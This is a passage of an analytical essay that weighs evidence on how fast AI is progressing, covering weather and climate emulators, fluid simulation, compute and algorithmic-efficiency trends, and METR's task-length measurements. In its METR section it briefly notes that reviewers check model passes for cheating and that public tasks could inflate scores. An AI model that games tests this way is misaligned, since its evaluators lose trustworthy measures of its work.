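| 5 years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

After two years the three scenarios differ by at most about five hours, which is hard to detect with a few dozen storms a season. After five years they are easy to tell apart. Even the steepest scenario grows linearly rather than exponentially.

Some evidence suggests that AI has produced more than one jump. Alet and colleagues also measured accuracy for ordinary weather, which provides much more data than storms. In three-day forecasts, WeatherNext Cyclones had a lead-time advantage of 26 hours over ECMWF's physics ensemble and 15 hours over GenCast, which implies that GenCast had an advantage of roughly 11 hours over the physics ensemble. Two gains of about half a day, from models developed within a few years of each other, are much faster progress than one day per decade.

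Two improvements are too few to show whether the gains are growing, though. The second came from DeepMind changing the type of network and adding the storm database, and each change can be made only once. A lasting change in the rate of progress would require such improvements to keep coming.

Jacobs quotes Lowry, who told Ars Technica that AI models' "improvement curve could be exponential" because developers can retrain them quickly on new data. Retraining alone is unlikely to produce exponential improvement. The usual training record begins in 1979, so another year of weather adds only about 2 per cent to it, and that percentage shrinks every year. Faster progress would have to come from better models or new kinds of observation.

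### Record-breaking weather

An emulator learns from past weather, so its hardest test is weather outside the range of its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's main physics model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The comparison uses every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind speed at a place on land broke that place's 1979 to 2017 record for the calendar month. There were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places during the same event.

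Most of the AI models predicted average weather better than the physics model did, but the physics model was better on all three kinds of weather record at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

This result arises partly because developers trained GraphCast and similar models to minimise the average squared error, which is lowest when a model predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of 36 degrees and a 30 per cent chance of 42, and the local record is 40. The mean is 37.8 degrees, so even a perfectly informed model of this type would not predict a record. A physics model computes one possible future, so it might predict 42 degrees.

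Testing only the days on which records occurred also favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the days for which a model had forecast a record, and the physics model still performed best. In a later paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both missed records and false alarms for 2022. The physics model missed 47 per cent of heat records, compared with 73 per cent for the AI model Aurora. However, 65 per cent of the records that the physics model predicted did not happen, compared with 29 per cent for Aurora. The physics model therefore ranks first if the score ignores false alarms, but Aurora does if it penalises them heavily. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about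 extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them.

Newer AI models produce ensembles and don't have to predict the mean. Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same history. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested this on heat in 2022 with two DeepMind ensembles, one based on GenCast and the other its successor, WeatherNext 2. For forecasts three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 21 and 24 per cent better than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI ensembles.

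A standard statistical correction of the physics ensemble reduced its misses to between 9 and 16 per cent, about the same as for the AI models. The AI models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble, but by a smaller margin, so some of their original lead came from comparing them with an uncorrected ensemble.

The result also depends on which weather data the models are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022. The first contained about 796,000 record-breaking cases and the second about 623,000, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The AI models clearly did better on the first reconstruction, but the results were mixed on the second. At 5,778 weather stations, which provide a more independent check, the AI models again did better, but by a smaller margin. They missed about half of the records, compared with 62 to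 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

The physics models therefore no longer have an advantage on extreme heat, at least in the one year tested. It is still unclear whether they keep it for record rainfall and the rarest storms, because there are far fewer cases to test.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers simulate fluids to design aircraft, engines and pipes, and many papers report that neural networks solve the equations hundreds or thousands of times faster than conventional programs. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) examined this research in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They searched systematically for papers that used machine learning to solve fluid equations and reported beating a standard method, and found 76. They then checked whether each comparison was fair. A fair comparison had to meet two conditions:

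- The two methods must be equally accurate or take equal time.
- The conventional method must be an efficient one for that problem.

The baseline was weak in 60 of the 76 papers (79 per cent). McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers under-report negative results.

A weak baseline can make a neural network's speed-up look huge. If the cells in a conventional simulation of a two-dimensional flow are made eight times wider, the simulation needs 64 times fewer cells and about eight times fewer time steps, so it runs about 512 times faster but is less accurate. A neural network that runs 500 times faster than the original simulation but is only as accurate as the coarse one is no improvement over the coarse one, yet a paper that reported only its speed would describe a 500-fold improvement.

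Given this finding, a chart of published speed-ups over time would reflect the choice of baseline as much as the quality of the AI. Neural networks may still be useful for fluids. In 16 of the papers the comparison was not weak, and a network that engineers can reuse for thousands of similar designs may save more computation than its training required.

Later work has improved the data more than the comparisons with conventional solvers. The Well, which Ruben Ohana and colleagues released in late 2024, collects 15 terabytes of physics simulations in 16 datasets. Researchers can use it to test neural networks on the same problems, which makes progress among networks easier to measure. But its published benchmark compares networks with one another, so it cannot show whether the best one beats an efficient conventional solver at equal accuracy. The Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026 don't answer that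 question either, because they concern what the equations allow rather than how to solve them quickly.

### Molecules and climate

Simulations of proteins calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms slightly and repeat. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Many proteins take that long or longer to change shape. Drug designers want to know which shapes a protein takes because some expose places where a drug could bind.

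BioEmu, a model from Microsoft, generates a protein's shapes directly, without simulating each step of its motion. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* that it produces thousands of independent structures per hour on one graphics processor. Its estimates of the energy differences between shapes agree with long simulations and experiments to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At body temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of one shape to another about fivefold. That accuracy is enough to identify which shapes matter, but often not to determine exactly how common each one is. Unlike a conventional simulation, BioEmu also does not show how the protein moves from one shape to another.

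The time savings depended on a very large amount of earlier physics simulation. The training data included more than 200 milliseconds of conventional simulation, or about 100 trillion steps at two femtoseconds each. With that done, each new protein takes little computation, provided it behaves like the ones in the training data. Extending the method to very different molecules may require more simulation first.

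Climate emulators have a similar limitation. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates about 1,500 years of the global atmosphere per day of computing, while conventional climate models usually simulate a few years to a few dozen. However, its atmosphere is simplified, with cells about 100 kilometres wide and only eight vertical layers. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2025) found that ACE2 reproduced the effects of El Niño and the warming of the past 80 years well when given the observed sea temperatures. But when they changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic.

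Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in the historical record, so a network trained on that record has little information about the effect of each alone. Researchers can use physics models to simulate combinations missing from the record and add the results to the training data. Until they do, running ACE2 faster produces more simulated years but does not reduce the error.

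## Computing power, algorithms and money behind the gains

Over decades, results have tended to improve as computing power grew, although faster computing does not automatically make a simulation more accurate. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured this relationship in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, computing power had to grow exponentially for results to improve by steady amounts.

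### Computing power and results in five domains

For each domain, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line of the form

performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. R², the share of variation the line explains, would be 100 per cent if every point lay on the line.

| Domain | Measure | Data points | Gain per tenfold computing | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing |
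|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error | 22 | 0.33°F less | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | GDT score | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration | Successful wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

For weather four to seven days ahead, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power is 0.30 to 0.36 degrees, and computing explains 73 to 92 per cent of the variation. The paper's overall range for this share is 49 to 94 per cent.

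The data are much better for some domains than for others. The chess records run from 1957 to 2019. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from the CASP contests but could get computing figures for only five models, and they had to estimate the figure for one of these, the first AlphaFold, from a similar program. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and the third had implausible ones.

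The weather equation shows what the central finding means in practice. For forecasts three days ahead,

error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 · log₁₀(C)

where C is the capacity of the US weather agency NOAA's computers in gigaflops (billions of operations per second). The predicted error is 4.0 degrees with a thousand gigaflops, 3.0 with a million and 2.0 with a billion. The second improvement of one degree takes a thousand times as much extra computing as the first.

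NOAA's computing power grew by about 51 per cent a year, or tenfold every five and a half years, so the equation predicts a gain of about 0.06 degrees a year. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, also about 0.06 degrees a year. So a domain can improve at a steady pace for 45 years while only its inputs grow exponentially. If computing power had grown by 20 per cent a year, the equation would predict less than half the yearly gain.

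### How far the finding goes

Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the unit. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, so their odds doubled roughly every three years, which looks like exponential progress when measured in odds instead of ratings.

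The weather data fit a slow exponential almost as well as a straight line. In a second set of regressions, Thompson and colleagues took the logarithm of the error as well as of computing power, and computing power explained 92 per cent of the variation, compared with 94 per cent in the first set. In this second fit, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 8 per cent, so the error halves roughly every 47 years at the rate NOAA's computing power has grown. In both fits, the forecasts improved far more slowly than the computers.

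The percentages are also weaker evidence about causes than they look. NOAA's computing power rose so regularly that the calendar year alone explains 98 per cent of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite coverage, would correlate with forecast accuracy about as well. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers test the effect of computing directly. For example, NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see what a machine twice as fast would achieve. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not show that it produced 94 per cent of the improvement.

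Because algorithms and machines improved together, the regression attributes much of the algorithms' effect to computing power. In the chess regression, factors other than computing power account for only 12 per cent of the variation. But Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue beat in 1997 with far more computing power. They acknowledge that their figure for computing implicitly includes the algorithms needed to use it.

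### AlphaFold and AI weather models

The old curve gives a rough estimate of the computing needed for an extra day of warning. At a million gigaflops, the fitted error is 3.0 degrees three days ahead and 3.4 degrees four days ahead. Making the four-day forecast as good as the three-day one would take about 15 times as much computing, and making the five-day forecast as good as the four-day one would take about 40 times as much. At NOAA's growth rate, those increases take between six and nine years, close to the traditional pace of one day per decade.

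AI weather models gained up to about a day on physics models without a similar increase in computing. Once trained, they need very little computing to make a forecast. Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. At top speed, the chips would perform about 2.1 × 10²² operations in that time. One of NOAA's two 14.5-petaflop weather supercomputers could perform as many in about 17 days. The comparison favors the AI model, because AI chips do less precise arithmetic and because it leaves out the decades of computing by physics models that went into the training data. Even so, a weather agency could train such a model on a computer of the size it already owns.

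It is unclear how much of AlphaFold 2's breakthrough came from computing power. Thompson and colleagues put its computing at 12.2 trillion gigaflops, for which their protein equation predicts a score of about 89, close to the 92 it actually scored. But AlphaFold 2 is one of only five points used to fit the equation and lies at the far end of the range, so it pulls the line strongly towards itself. It also used a new kind of network, and the regression cannot show what the methods of 2016 would have scored with the same computing power. The line also cannot predict later progress, because it passes 100, the highest possible score, with about 50 times more computing.

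In both fields, a new method produced, or at least could have produced, one large improvement beyond the earlier trend. The past relationship between computing and results therefore no longer predicts future gains, but this does not make progress exponential, because further gains from the new method may again need ever larger increases in computing.

### Training compute and spending

General-purpose language models use far more computing than these specialised systems. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had been growing four- to fivefold a year for leading models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Cottier and colleagues, found that year that the cost of training these models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Cheaper and better chips account for much of the difference.

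Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates a lower rate of about 3.3-fold a year. Developing a leading model now costs several billion dollars, according to Second Thoughts, and only five companies have been able to spend that much.

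Individual models have not followed this growth smoothly. Each new GPT model used to need about 100 times more computing than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. Instead, it used less than its predecessor in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance, and OpenAI did not have enough chips to spare. It had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up about half of them for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still have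 to grow about fivefold a year.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Capability kept rising through this pause, so something other than larger training runs must have contributed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. People usually call this algorithmic progress, although data may be a large part of it.

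Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed. They scored models on one capability scale built from many benchmarks and related the scores to training compute:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the number of training operations and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The equation has the same shape as the one for chess and weather, with each tenfold increase in computing adding the same amount. The estimate takes two steps:

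1. Within a family of models that share one training recipe, b stays the same, so the scores of larger and smaller models reveal k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168.
2. With k known, b follows for every other model. For the leading ones it rose by 0.297 a year.

Better algorithms therefore cut the computing needed for a fixed capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. This estimate is very uncertain. The value of k comes from only 12 models by a single company, and the different families give yearly gains from fourfold to twentyfold. Including statistical error widens the range to between no gain and fiftyfold.

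Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, so algorithms would account for a little over half of the improvement. The remaining 0.25 points correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's separate figure. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithms a larger share, perhaps 60 or 80 per cent, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

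An earlier study covering 2012 to 2023 found a lower yearly gain, about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much higher one, 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It counts the training that follows pretraining and fits its trend to the models that reached each capability with the least computing. A company can save far more computing when it repeats what others have done than when it has to do it first, so the higher number does not mean that the best models are improving 60-fold a year.

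The effects of algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate, because many new methods help much only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10 per cent in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Most of that gain would not appear without the growth in computing power.

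Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under that model, a company with the same staff and ten times the research compute would progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but if the model is roughly right, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress as well.

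### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That is less than a tenth of what the old GPT pattern implied for 2025. If efficiency did improve sixfold a year, 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would achieve the same as 3.6 × 10²⁷ with the algorithms of late 2024.

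Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it. A developer can therefore have a very large and growing budget even if its final run is small.

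A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting him. Other companies may also need more computing for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company cannot see its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

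Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

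Improvement on this measure accelerated sevenfold, but Radar Digital reports that measures of what the models can do showed no equivalent change. Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, so later training must have produced most of the difference. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in OpenAI's curve is at least partly a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

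### Rising cost per task

Ord has raised a broader objection to charts of AI progress: developers may be getting higher scores by spending more on each attempt. A reasoning model can use more computing power on each problem, so a model that is cheap to train is no longer necessarily cheap to use. A comment on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* makes the same point about efficiency estimates that count only training.

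In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examines METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. He notes that over about seven years, models grew roughly 4,000-fold in size and the text they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, though efficiency gains offset part of the resulting increase in cost. If task length and cost per task both triple each year, AI stays equally expensive relative to a person paid by the hour. If costs rise faster than task length, the newest models become less competitive even as their time horizons grow. Ord finds moderate evidence that this has been happening at the frontier.

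The time horizons METR measures have grown about 6.9-fold a year since 2023, so the cost of the longest tasks could rise almost as fast without making AI more expensive per hour of human work replaced. METR's chart of time horizons does not show the cost of running each model on each task, so it cannot be used to check whether costs have stayed below that limit.

Improving a model through reinforcement learning can also take a lot of computing power. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models. Letting a model work 100 times longer on each problem raised its score about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning did. Both gains were roughly linear in the logarithm of computing power, as in chess and weather forecasting.

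Some frontier model prices rose in 2026. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost about five times more than earlier models, which he takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. He argues that larger training runs make future capabilities arrive sooner, but that a company cannot keep increasing them at that rate. Claude Fable 5's larger budget on the Remote Labor Index may also account for part of its higher score.

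The main reply is that the price of any fixed level of performance falls very quickly. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper co-written by Thompson, estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year on several kinds of benchmark. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, a figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts for the cost of running models. That essay attributes most of the saving to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Someone has to pay for the larger model first, so the cheaper models depend on continued spending on frontier models.

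The cost of achieving a high score on one well-known test fell much faster than that. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per task. A year later the test's organisers reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 per task, a nearly 390-fold drop in cost. Developers knew the test well by then and may have trained their models for it, so the cost of other work has probably fallen less.

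Ord's objection and the reply to it are compatible, because the objection concerns the most difficult tasks a model can do at any price, while the reply concerns tasks that earlier models could already do. A chart of the best scores can exaggerate progress when budgets are rising, but on ARC-AGI-1 it would have hidden nearly all of the progress. Testing each year's models on the same tasks with the same budget would separate improvements in the models from increases in spending, though the budget would have to be large enough for the older models to finish the tasks.

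## The length of task that AI can complete

METR gives successive general-purpose models largely the same tasks and counts failures as well as successes, so its results can support a growth-rate estimate. By its measure, the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every few months since 2023. The exact pace depends on which tasks METR includes, and the newest measurements rely mostly on estimates of how long the tasks would take a person.

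### How METR calculates a time horizon

From January 2026 METR calculated time horizons, the task lengths at which it expects models to succeed half the time, from 228 mostly software-related tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR turns the results into a trend in four steps:

1. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.
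2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.
4. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that set records, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

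The curve in step 3, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in full, is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

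The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work by itself. An AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

METR puts the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80 per cent horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. The first is about 10.3 times the second, so

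β = ln 4 / ln 10.3 ≈ 0.6

For a 4-hour task, t/h is one third, and the formula gives a 66 per cent chance of success. For a 40-hour task it gives 33 per cent. The second figure is an extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

A slope of 0.6 is shallow, so making a task ten times longer, from 4 hours to 40, only halves the predicted success rate. It also means that raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent requires tasks a tenth as long. The 80 per cent reading is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

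A model with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length can still consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The way the curve is fitted means that a model's 50 per cent horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens its curve. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons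 by up to 100 per cent.

### Results from 2019 to early 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They tested models going back to GPT-2 (2019) on 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-tested 14 models. The table starts with five of those results, which METR calculated before it corrected a modelling error in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

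| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
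| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The overall doubling time remained 196 days, partly because METR kept the old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But for models since 2023, METR's estimate fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth factor from about 4.6 to 6.9. Most of that change came from the new tasks rather than from newer models. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35 and 57 per cent lower on the new set than on the old one, while GPT-5 scored 55 per cent higher, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Counting only models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

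Individual measurements are too imprecise to show a change of pace. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew about 12-fold in a year, or one doubling every 3.3 months. Lee quotes an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, and David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The doubling time would be 5.2 months if the true horizon were 5 hours and 2 months if it were 66.

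Each doubling of task length may not be equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been rapid partly because the longer tasks in this range were barely harder.

### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's 50 per cent point, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in May 2026, the set had almost no tasks left that were long enough for it to fail. The horizon could then come out at 10 hours or 50, depending on the shape of the curve and a handful of results, so METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. METR's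 *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

This ceiling affects the 80 per cent horizon less. Naam puts Mythos at about 4 hours on METR's 80 per cent chart, which is more than three times as long as Opus 4.6 and well within the range that the tasks cover. Mythos was therefore probably a large improvement, even though METR could not tell how much its 50 per cent horizon had grown.

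The shortage of tasks affected earlier measurements too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the leading models of 2025 had reached. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

METR can partly check this, because it keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50 per cent horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did so well on a few public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other problems of this type. The high scores may well be genuine, but the leading model's horizon still depends heavily on a few problems.

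### The November 2026 update

METR has since added longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. The horizon continues to double about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it tenfold in a year.

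That pace lies between METR's two January estimates, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it doesn't clearly show that growth has sped up or slowed, especially since the January revision showed how much new tasks can change the trend.

It is fast compared with earlier projections, though. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original paper, extended the trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, so at 3.6 months each, a model would reach that horizon around mid-2027.

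In the update, METR also tested work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff scored, and none of the evaluations was good enough to use. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at this task, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are few and have no length in hours, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. But they suggest that progress on work a program can mark may not carry over fully to choosing a research direction, where the results take longer to judge.

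### How accurate are the human times?

Most of the human times in the November update are estimates. Reliance on estimates was already a serious problem in the January set, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR calculates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of estimates within a factor of four.

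These errors probably make the horizons of the best models too long, because some of the tasks with the longest listed times are there only because someone overestimated them. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30 per cent, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. As a simpler test, METR cut every listed time above eight hours to eight. Recent horizons then fell by only 10 to 15 per cent, and some still exceeded eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks cannot explain the long horizons.

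Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR's contractors are not typical, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR also acknowledges in its original research that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on which people provide the human times.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of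 the calculation.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, unlike one that affects every horizon equally. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons and overestimate the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

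### Clean tasks and real work

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Witkin calls them contrived, and cites METR's own list of differences from real work. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, seldom require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and rarely include a penalty for mistakes. METR agrees that they are "cleaner" than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones. However, performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks, which is some evidence that the growth rate applies more widely than the horizons do.

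Automatic marking also makes the results look better. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the solutions that METR then reviewed by hand was ready to use. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. A person could have fixed many of these fairly quickly, so the model had done useful work, but it had not completed the tasks.

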